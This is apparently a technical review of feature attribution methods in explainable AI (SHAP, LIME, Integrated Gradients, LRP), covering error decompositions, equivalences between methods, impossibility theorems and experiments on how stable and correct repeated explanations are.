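The second identity concerns several explanations $x_1,\dots,x_M$ of the same prediction, with mean $\bar x$:

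$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_k\|x_k-a\|^2}_{\text{average error}}=\underbrace{\|\bar x-a\|^2}_{\text{error of the mean}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_k\|x_k-\bar x\|^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in 1995 for ensembles (groups of models that predict jointly), where it is called the "ambiguity decomposition". *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it by the same expansion as above, in which the cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) points out that it is a rearranged special case of the bias-variance identity, with an average over a finite set in place of an expectation.

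If the correct scores are again $(0.5, 0.3)$, and one method gives $(0.7, 0.1)$ while another gives $(0.3, 0.5)$, each has a squared error of 0.08. Their mean is correct, so the spread equals the average error. If both methods give $(0.7, 0.1)$, the average error is still 0.08, but the spread is zero and the mean also has a squared error of 0.08.

Since the error of the mean cannot be negative, the spread is a lower bound on the average error, and computing it does not require knowing $a$. For two explanations, the spread is a quarter of the squared distance between them, so at least one lies at least half that distance from the correct answer. Explanations A and B in the earlier loan example are 0.21 apart. If they came from two runs of one explainer, at least one would be off by 0.10 or more. If the spread is zero, the lower bound is also zero, which holds for any set of explanations.

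The identity in this form holds only for squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to other error measures that have their own bias-variance decomposition. For lists of top features, counting similarly shows that disagreement guarantees some error but agreement does not rule it out. Alice's two top-three lists share no features, and the correct top three has only three members, so at most three of the six entries can be correct. If the two lists were identical, all six entries could be right or all six wrong.

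The two identities combine when $K$ methods each involve chance. Let $X_k$ be one run of method $k$, let $m_k$ be that method's average over endless runs, and let $\bar m$ be the mean of these averages:

$$\frac1K\sum_k\mathbb E\|X_k-a\|^2=\|\bar m-a\|^2+\frac1K\sum_k\|m_k-\bar m\|^2+\frac1K\sum_k\mathbb E\|X_k-m_k\|^2$$

Rerunning a method reveals the variance, which is the last term, and comparing methods reveals the spread between them, which is the middle term. Neither reveals $\|\bar m-a\|^2$, the error that the methods share. For instance, suppose two methods have mean outputs of $(0.7, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.1)$, each with a variance of 0.01, and the truth is still $(0.5, 0.3)$. The expected error is 0.060, made up of 0.010 from variance, 0.005 from spread and 0.045 from shared error. An auditor who reran and compared both methods many times would find only the variance and the spread,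 which are a quarter of the expected error.

### Agreement that follows from algebra

Some methods agree on a certain type of model because their formulas are algebraically equivalent there. This agreement is not evidence of accuracy, as the earlier calculation showed.

In the simplest case, a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$, the plain gradient gives feature $i$ the score $w_i$. Gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, gives $w_ix_i$, as does Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives the SHAP score as $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. This holds even for correlated features if SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the present ones. All these scores contain the same weight, so the methods agree after conversion to a common form. For example, dividing each SHAP score by $x_i-\mu_i$,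 where that is not zero, gives the gradient score $w_i$.

Without the conversion, even the rankings can differ. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1+10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. Suppose $x_1$ is \$100,000 and $x_2$ is \$1,000. The gradient, which measures how much another dollar in each investment would add to the predicted capital, ranks $x_2$ first, by 10 to 1.05. Gradient × input, which measures how much of the predicted capital comes from each investment, ranks $x_1$ first, by \$105,000 to \$10,000.

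Ancona and colleagues also prove equivalences for networks that are not linear. They consider three more methods:

- Occlusion sets one feature to zero and records how much the output falls.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The $\epsilon$ version adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator so that the division never blows up.
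- DeepLIFT works backwards in the same way but divides up differences from a baseline. Its standard version uses what its inventors call the Rescale rule.

Each unit in such a network computes $z$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to it. The gradient multiplies the weights along each path by the derivatives $\sigma'(z)$. Ancona and colleagues show that $\epsilon$-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input with each $\sigma'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a ReLU, both $\sigma'(z)$ and $\sigma(z)/z$ are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the two methods give the same scores.

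Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result as gradient × input for a ReLU network without bias terms. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies the output by $\alpha$. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so averaging it along that line changes nothing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, build networks without bias terms so that a single backward pass gives the same result as the integral.

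| Methods with identical scores | Conditions |
|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-LRP and gradient × input | ReLU is the only nonlinearity; the LRP denominator includes each unit's bias term; $\epsilon$ is negligible |
| $\epsilon$-LRP and DeepLIFT (Rescale) | No bias terms; every nonlinearity maps zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do; DeepLIFT's baseline is zero; $\epsilon$ is negligible |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | No bias terms; ReLU is the only nonlinearity; the baseline is zero |
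| All four of these methods and occlusion | The model is linear; every baseline is zero; $\epsilon$ is negligible |

The LRP equivalences also require that the network never multiplies two units together, which excludes language networks whose gates do this. Ancona and colleagues found that $\epsilon$-LRP diverged from the other methods in networks with sigmoid units, which do not map zero to zero. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all five methods gave the same results, because the network behaved almost linearly.

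Gradient × input, $\epsilon$-LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients always agree on a ReLU network without bias terms, but their shared answer can differ from those of other methods. For example, such a network can compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$. At the input $(1,3)$, all four methods return $(1,0)$, while the Shapley calculation gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Occlusion returns $(1,1)$, because setting either feature to zero reduces the output to zero.

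Two methods can estimate the same quantity even if one only queries the model and the other uses its gradients. C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a line to the outputs. SmoothGrad adds the same noise and averages the gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that both converge to the same explanation, because under Gaussian noise the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average slope of the function. The two methods therefore also share any bias.

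The one-feature function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ shows how the majority result can depend on which explanation methods are counted. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient × input and $\epsilon$-LRP are also 0. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and SHAP, all with a baseline of 0, give the feature a score of 1. The seven methods produce only two distinct answers, with four methods giving 1 and three giving 0, and omitting two of those four would reverse the majority.

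### Exact methods that must disagree

Both answers in that vote are correct, since the local slope is 0 and the contribution relative to the baseline is 1. More computation cannot make the methods agree, because each has already computed its target quantity correctly.

Such differences also occur within SHAP, because the average output $v(S)$ can be defined in two ways. The conditional version, Lundberg and Lee's definition, averages over people who share the known values. The interventional (or marginal) version, the usual approximation, draws the other values from the background data regardless of the known ones.

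*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the two using a model that ignores one of its features. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$. Both features are 1 or −1 with equal probability, so each has mean 0. The input is $(1,1)$.

| Known features | $v$, interventional | $v$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
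| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only where $x_2$ alone is known. Someone who learns that $x_2=1$ can infer that $x_1=1$ and hence that the output is 1, but setting $x_2$ to 1 does not change the output. The score of $x_2$ averages its effect when it joins first and when it joins second. This is $\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$ in the interventional version and $\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$ in the conditional version. The exact scores are therefore $(1,0)$ in the interventional version and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in the conditional version.

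These lists also show why the spread identity needs a single correct answer. Each list is exactly right for its own definition, but applying the identity mechanically to their squared distance of 0.5 would give an average squared error of at least 0.125.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. A model's inputs cause its output, so an input's effect is what happens to the output when someone sets that input, regardless of its correlations in the outside world. The conditional version can give a non-zero score to a feature that the model never uses. A creditor that must report the factors it "actually considered" would have trouble justifying such a score.

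The interventional version can also be criticized. Adding the term $10\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ to the model leaves the output for every real applicant unchanged, because they all have $x_1=x_2$ and the term is zero. But the interventional calculation also queries the model at $(1,-1)$, a combination that no applicant has, so the scores change from $(1,0)$ to $(6,-5)$. The conditional scores remain $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Whether an explanation should include behaviour on impossible applicants depends on its purpose. People who debug a model may well want to know about this behaviour, while Alice probably does not.

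*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) observes that many different Shapley values exist for one model, even though the Shapley value is known as the unique fair division. The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the value function $v$, but not which $v$ to use.

### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all solve the same kind of problem. Each one replaces the model $f$ with a simple function $g$, here a linear one, that best matches $f$ over a neighbourhood of the input:

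$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here $x_0$ is the input, $\mathcal G$ is the set of simple functions, $\xi$ is a random perturbation drawn from a distribution $\mathcal Z$, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ only in $\mathcal Z$ and $\ell$.

| Method | How the input varies | What $g$ has to match |
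|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | Features switched to zero, with different weights on the combinations | Outputs |

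On this account, two explanations may disagree because each is accurate in a different neighbourhood of the input. Han and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from twenty features of a country. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations, and the five other methods formed a second cluster. The researchers then altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. When they replaced those features with zero, the methods that scale inputs or switch features off did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A test of faithfulness therefore favours methods that use the same neighbourhood as the test.

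Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the largest mismatch, over all inputs, between $f$ and the function in $\mathcal G$ that best approximates it. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest mismatch is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

For $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 2, and mismatch measured as the absolute difference, the straight line with the smallest maximum error is $0.25+0.5x$. It is off by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2, and every other line is off by at least 0.25 somewhere, so $d(f,\mathcal G)=0.25$. The tangent at $x=2$ is the constant 1, which matches $f$ exactly from 1 to 2 but is off by 1 at $x=0$.

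The theorem is trivial when $f$ belongs to $\mathcal G$, since $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is then zero. It also does not locate the bad neighbourhood, which may be far from any input that matters to the user. But it does rule out a method that is best for every purpose. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood, and that the choice of method follows from this.

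Methods with similar neighbourhoods can also make the same error. Han and colleagues use sine functions to show that switching features on and off can completely fail to capture a model's behaviour. A simple case is $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$. The output is 0 both with the feature present and with it set to zero, so LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all give the feature a score of 0. Integrated Gradients from zero does too, because its scores must add up to $f(1)-f(0)$. But the slope at $x=1$ is $-\pi$, so the output is very sensitive to small changes in the feature, and it would be wrong to conclude from the four matching scores that the model ignores it.

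### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger negative result, about the neighbourhood the user cares about, for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

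The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature $x_j$ changes by up to $\delta$, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower Alice's chance of approval. The theorem treats this as a choice between two hypotheses, and the user has to decide from the attribution scores alone. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the null hypothesis, that the user correctly retains it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the alternative, that the user correctly rejects the null. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

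$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values beyond the neighbourhood on both sides, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units meet the second assumption.

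A one-feature example shows how the proof works. The applicant is at $x=0$, a single baseline applicant is at $x=-1$, and the neighbourhood runs from −0.2 to 0.2. In the neighbourhood, one model rises, with $f(x)=x$, and another falls, with $f(x)=-x$. To the left of the neighbourhood, each model continues in a straight line to the value −0.5 at $x=-1$. Any complete method must give the feature the score $f(0)-f(-1)=0.5$ in both models, so a user who sees 0.5 cannot tell which model produced it. If the decision rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability $p$ at that score, specificity is at most $1-p$ and sensitivity is at most $p$.

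In this example, exact SHAP and exact Integrated Gradients both return 0.5 on every run for both models, so reproducibility and agreement are perfect. Yet a higher income helps the applicant in one model and hurts in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model with that behaviour on which every complete and linear method returns that score. The score of 0.5 correctly measures how far the output exceeds the baseline output, but it does not show whether a higher income would help the applicant.

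Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case values over all models in the class, and trained models may rarely come close to the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the input at $x=1$, and a baseline with mean zero whose $n$th power averages between ½ and 1. For these models, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope with probability greater than ¼.

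They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and found each network's true local behaviour by altering one feature at a time and querying the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

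The theorem leaves a good deal standing:

- It does not apply when the user knows that the model is linear, since the methods then recover its behaviour exactly.
- The plain gradient, which is not complete, answers questions about sufficiently small changes without error.
- Direct queries also work. To find out whether a model with a known limit on its steepness responds to a feature, a user can try many values and look at the outputs. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries detect a response of 1 per cent over nine times in ten, with no false alarms.
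- The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

The direct query may be the best option for Alice, because the bank can change the income on her application and run the model again.

Later papers examine when an explanation is informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that for black boxes such as deep networks and random forests, a single local explanation supports no conclusion about the decision function unless one can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. For example, a slope of 0.5 at one point puts no limit on the output a distance of 0.1 away. But if the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the output must rise by between 0.045 and 0.055 over that distance. This is an argument for requiring explanations to stay similar under small input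 changes. Rerunning the explainer on the same input cannot establish that kind of consistency.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) attributes the difficulty to correlated features rather than complicated models. It contains a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups instead of single features. In the copied-feature example above, interventional and conditional SHAP divide the credit as $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but both give the pair a total of 1. Reporting only this total would remove the disagreement, but readers could no longer tell which of the two features the model uses.

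*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also deals with correlated features, in the context of retraining. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which is that equally good models exist that rely on different features. Suppose that one trained model relies mainly on income and an equally accurate one relies mainly on a near copy of income. A faithful ranking must put income above the copy for the first model and below it for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be faithful and stable across the two models only if it leaves these features unranked. A computer has checked the four-line proof in the proof language Lean, which guarantees the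 logic but not that a given dataset has the Rashomon property. The theorem does not apply when a bank explains one fixed model, because the contradiction requires two models.

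## Experiments that run one method repeatedly on the same model

Running an explainer repeatedly on the same model and input shows how much its explanations vary. This variance is the part of the explainer's error that researchers can measure without knowing the correct explanation. LIME, which samples at random, was an early subject of such experiments.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, studied a model that predicts loan repayment from 20 features and was trained on records from several Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one customer, keeping seven features each time, and summarized the runs with two indices. The variables stability index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The coefficients stability index measures how often the 95 per cent confidence intervals around the coefficients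 from two runs overlap. Both indices were high under one choice of settings, but with a badly chosen neighbourhood width and penalty, the runs gave very different explanations.

A low value of the second index means that the runs differ by more than their stated margins of error. A high value can occur even when the coefficients vary widely between runs, because noisier coefficients have wider confidence intervals. If the intervals are correct, those from two runs overlap about 99 per cent of the time, however noisy the coefficients are. Visani and colleagues warn that even when runs agree, the explanations may be "not really close to the Machine Learning model".

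Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case, using 1,000 altered cases and selecting five features in each run. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed. In a further 20 runs, the top feature was the same in 61 per cent of pairs of runs, as it would be if one feature came top in fifteen runs and another in five.

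### Why LIME's runs differ

For tabular data, LIME proceeds in four steps:

1. It draws artificial cases from a normal distribution fitted to the training data and queries the model on each.
2. It weights the cases by their closeness to the input.
3. It selects features one at a time, usually with a procedure called the lasso. The feature most correlated with the outputs enters first, followed by the one most correlated with what remains unexplained.
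4. It fits the final coefficients using only the selected features.

Only the first step is random, but the third can magnify its effect, since a tiny difference in correlation decides whether a feature appears at all. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the estimated correlations of the two leading candidates, $n$ the number of artificial cases, and $s^2/n$ the variance of $\hat c_1-\hat c_2$. Zhou and colleagues show that a second run will keep the two in the same order with probability of about $1-\alpha$ or more if

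$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The factor of 2 is there because both runs contain sampling error.

Suppose the correlations differ by 0.02 and $s=0.5$. With 1,000 cases, a second run has about a 19 per cent chance of reversing the order. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,400 cases, or about 13,500 if the difference is only 0.01. If the two features matter equally, no number of cases will reduce it to 5 per cent. A reversal also changes what remains unexplained, so it can alter every later selection.

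### Remedies that reduce error and remedies that hide variation

| Remedy | What it changes | Variation between runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | Number of artificial cases | Falls | Sampling error falls |
| Adaptive sample size (S-LIME) | Number of cases, set by a statistical test | Falls | Sampling error falls |
| Prior knowledge (BayLIME) | Mixes the estimate with a fixed prior | Falls | Falls if the prior is good, may rise if it is bad |
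| Tuned neighbourhood (OptiLIME) | The region that LIME approximates | Falls as the region widens | The target quantity changes and the linear fit worsens |
| No sampling | Real records replace artificial cases | Disappears | Depends on how many records lie near the input |
| Fixed seed | Only which random draw the user sees | Disappears | Unchanged |

Taking more samples brings each run closer to the quantity LIME is estimating, but computing time rises in proportion. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 samples, each an altered copy of a photograph of a dog, and that three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different patches of the image.

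S-LIME uses the inequality above to set the number of cases. It tests each selection, and if the leading candidate is not far enough ahead, it draws more cases and starts again, up to a fixed maximum. On the breast tumour, with a maximum of 10,000 cases, all 20 runs agreed on the first four features. They still varied in the fifth, where two features had almost the same local effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest raising the maximum to settle the choice, but the variation correctly indicated a near tie.

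The gain was larger for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 features. Pairs of ordinary LIME runs ranked the same feature first 37 per cent of the time for one patient and 31 per cent for another, while S-LIME, using up to 100,000 samples, always ranked the same feature first. However, the researchers caution that a linear model with a few features might be unsuitable for approximating such a network, a problem that extra samples cannot fix.

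Zhou and colleagues also tried a function whose slopes are known:

$$f(x)=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.05)^2+5.2x_4+5x_5$$

At the point $(0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, the S-LIME paper gives LIME's expected selection order as $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$, $x_5$. S-LIME selected identical features in all 20 runs. But differentiating $f$ gives slopes of 10.9 for $x_1$ and 11.3 for $x_2$, so by slope $x_2$ should come before $x_1$. The published scores measure only agreement between runs, so selecting the two features consistently in either order would give perfect scores.

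BayLIME improves agreement by adding information that does not vary between runs. In the simplest case, with one feature, its estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+N}\,\mu_0+\frac{N}{\lambda+N}\,\hat\beta_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is a prior estimate of the coefficient, $\lambda$ is the number of samples the prior counts as, $\hat\beta_{\text{new}}$ is the estimate from the new samples, and $N$ is their effective number. Suppose the correct coefficient is 0.5 and the new estimates average 0.5 with a variance of 0.04. Giving the prior half the weight cuts the variance to 0.01. If the prior is 0.4, the expected squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.0125, but if the prior is −0.1, it rises to 0.10. The runs agree equally well in both cases, so rerunning BayLIME does not show whether the prior is good.

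Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that it would also be unwise to discard evidence without a sound reason. In their experiments with house prices, which repeated each explanation 200 times, agreement between runs sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, before rising. With very few samples, the explanation is almost entirely the prior, so BayLIME can be most reproducible when its explanations use the least information from the model.

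There is separate evidence that good priors improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues took image classifiers containing a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong classification, and used an imperfect backdoor detector as the prior. The overlap between the highlighted region and the true pattern was modestly higher with BayLIME than with LIME, at 0.406 versus 0.385 for one type of backdoor and 0.637 versus 0.599 for another.

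OptiLIME adjusts the width of LIME's neighbourhood. A wider neighbourhood gives significant weight to more of the artificial cases, which makes the fitted line more stable, but a straight line matches a curved model less well over a larger region. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, observed both effects on a one-dimensional curve. In their procedure, the user sets a minimum for $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit accounts for, and the procedure searches for the widest neighbourhood that meets it. The user therefore chooses explicitly how much fit to give up for stability. However, with a wider neighbourhood, the explanation describes how the model behaves over a broader range of applicants rather than close to this one.

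Visani and colleagues also found a fault in LIME's default settings. LIME fits its line with a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. This is useful when data are noisy, but LIME's data have no such noise because every output comes straight from the model. For one centred feature, the default penalty multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $A/(A+1)$, where $A$ is the weighted sum of the squared feature values. In a narrow neighbourhood most weights are tiny, so $A$ can be small. If $A=0.1$, the coefficient shrinks to an eleventh of its least-squares value and its variance to less than a hundredth. Repeated runs then give more similar coefficients because all of them are close to zero.

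Some versions of LIME avoid sampling by clustering the training data and using real records near the input. Visani and colleagues object that the approximation may be poor where there are few records. Fixing the random seed doesn't make an explanation more accurate, because it only repeats one draw from the same distribution. It lets an auditor recompute the published explanation, but it also lets a bank try several seeds and publish the most convenient result. With Kernel SHAP, a fixed seed may not even guarantee identical results, because the seed setting leaves some randomness uncontrolled.

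### Reproducibility and correctness on scanned documents

More recently, Telnoff and colleagues measured both agreement between runs and correctness. They used LIME to explain a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms, and compared nine ways of dividing the page into regions. Agreement rose with the number of altered copies under every division, but divisions with fewer regions needed fewer copies. To test correctness, they masked regions from most to least important (deletion) or revealed them in that order on a blank page (insertion), and averaged the classifier's output over the process. A correct explanation should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

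| How the page is divided | Agreement between runs (Spearman) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Superpixels (SLIC) | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Superpixels (Quickshift) | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The plain grid is the most reproducible division but not the most correct. Across the averages for the nine divisions, agreement between runs has a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with correctness measured by insertion, but −0.33 with correctness measured by deletion. Nine averages are too few for a firm conclusion, and the scores are hard to compare because the regions differ in size. Still, the data do not support using reproducibility to choose between divisions.

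Earlier research had shown that classifiers trained on this collection often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and the text-box version of LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. On those 15 pages, the SLIC superpixel version ranked the code in the top five only 5 times, and the code's average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC superpixels often merge the small code with its background. Agreement between runs was 0.79, so a user who reran the SLIC version would have seen fairly similar explanations that usually ranked the code low.

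### Repeated runs of SHAP

Hwang and colleagues studied SHAP more broadly, using four datasets and five types of model. They set separate seeds for training and explaining, so they could vary either one alone. The table gives their results from five runs of Kernel SHAP, with 100 random background rows, on a transformer neural network for tabular data when only the explainer's seed varied.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
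|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the reference level in Euclidean distance. Hwang and colleagues call this an "illusion of stability" and attribute it to features with nearly equal scores, which easily swap ranks.

The two measures were not equally strict, however. The reference level for top-three membership was so low that any change of membership exceeded it. For Euclidean distance, the reference came from dividing a total importance $T$ at random among the features. Feature $i$ gets a share $m_i$ on average, and $\kappa$ controls how closely each division follows these averages. If $X$ and $Y$ are two such divisions, their expected squared distance is

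$$\mathbb E\|X-Y\|^2=2T^2\,\frac{1-\sum_i m_i^2}{\kappa+1}$$

The reference level is the square root of this. For Give Me Some Credit, with $T=0.4$, its lowest value is about 0.125, which occurs when $\kappa=15$ and, on average, three of the ten features split 80 per cent of the total evenly and the other seven split the rest evenly. The runs with random rows were on average at most 0.010 from an explanation that used the whole training set, so the distance between two runs was on average at most 0.020 and could hardly have exceeded the reference level. The difference between 0 and 49 per cent is therefore partly due to the choice of reference level.

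On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs, and for 67.7 per cent of applicants it was not the same in all five runs. A bank that reported only the main reason for each refusal would often have reported a different one after a rerun. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature differed in only 4.4 and 5.9 per cent of pairs, so most of the changes in the top three were in second or third place.

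Explanations usually varied less when the model gave a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 than when it gave one near 0.5. But even for these confident predictions, the top three features sometimes changed, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset their rankings varied more than those of uncertain predictions for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a confident prediction may have scores that are all small, so their order changes easily.

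The instability also appeared in other versions of SHAP. Compress Then Explain (CTE) chooses background rows that closely represent the training data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced how often the top feature changed from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent of pairs, but on the two small datasets the top feature changed slightly more often. Conditional SHAP, tested on Diabetes, gave identical top-three sets in 83.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 77.0 per cent for the usual version. On a heart dataset with 278 features, the top three differed in about four out of five pairs.

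The experiments also varied the training seed. On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, but on the two large ones it generally changed them less.

Using more background rows reduced changes in the top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with such changes from 49 to 19 per cent. On Diabetes, changes fell to almost zero when SHAP used all 313 training rows, because no random step remained. On German Credit, the top three changed in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the neural networks even with all 790 rows, because SHAP still had to sample the subsets.

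### Reporting a distribution of explanations

Hwang and colleagues recommend that practitioners run the explainer several times and report the spread. For Alice, whom the model classed as a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94, five runs gave the following results:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
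| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

The researchers put a feature in the "stable core" if it reaches the top three in at least four of the five runs. Alice's stable core is empty, but her case is extreme. The median applicant in the same dataset has a stable core of three features, so the top three barely changes between runs.

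Five runs are enough to expose a case like Alice's but too few to measure it precisely. A feature that reaches the top three in 60 per cent of runs would pass the four-out-of-five rule about a third of the time. Hwang and colleagues describe the rule as illustrative, not as a validated safety threshold.

Repeating an explanation for one disputed decision takes little computing time. A full set of explanations for 9,000 applicants in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant for each run. For Alice, the bank could even remove the variation between runs instead of reporting it, by evaluating all 65,536 feature subsets with all 790 training rows as the background. This would take about 52 million model queries, or under an hour and a half at the same speed. The result would be the exact SHAP explanation for that background, although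 it could still be the wrong kind of explanation for her purpose.

### Stable explanations from compressed background data

K-Means can make the runs agree with less computation. It divides the training rows into 100 clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre, rounding each coordinate to a value that occurs in the data. Kernel SHAP then uses the centres as background rows, weighted by cluster size. The clustering starts randomly, but the explanations varied very little between runs.

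To see whether these explanations were also accurate, Hwang and colleagues compared them with a reference that used the whole training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, K-Means explanations were roughly 3 to 8 times as far from the reference as those with random rows. Their mean Euclidean distance from it was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the type of model, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference's in 89 per cent of explanations with K-Means, 16 per cent with CTE and 6 per cent with random rows.

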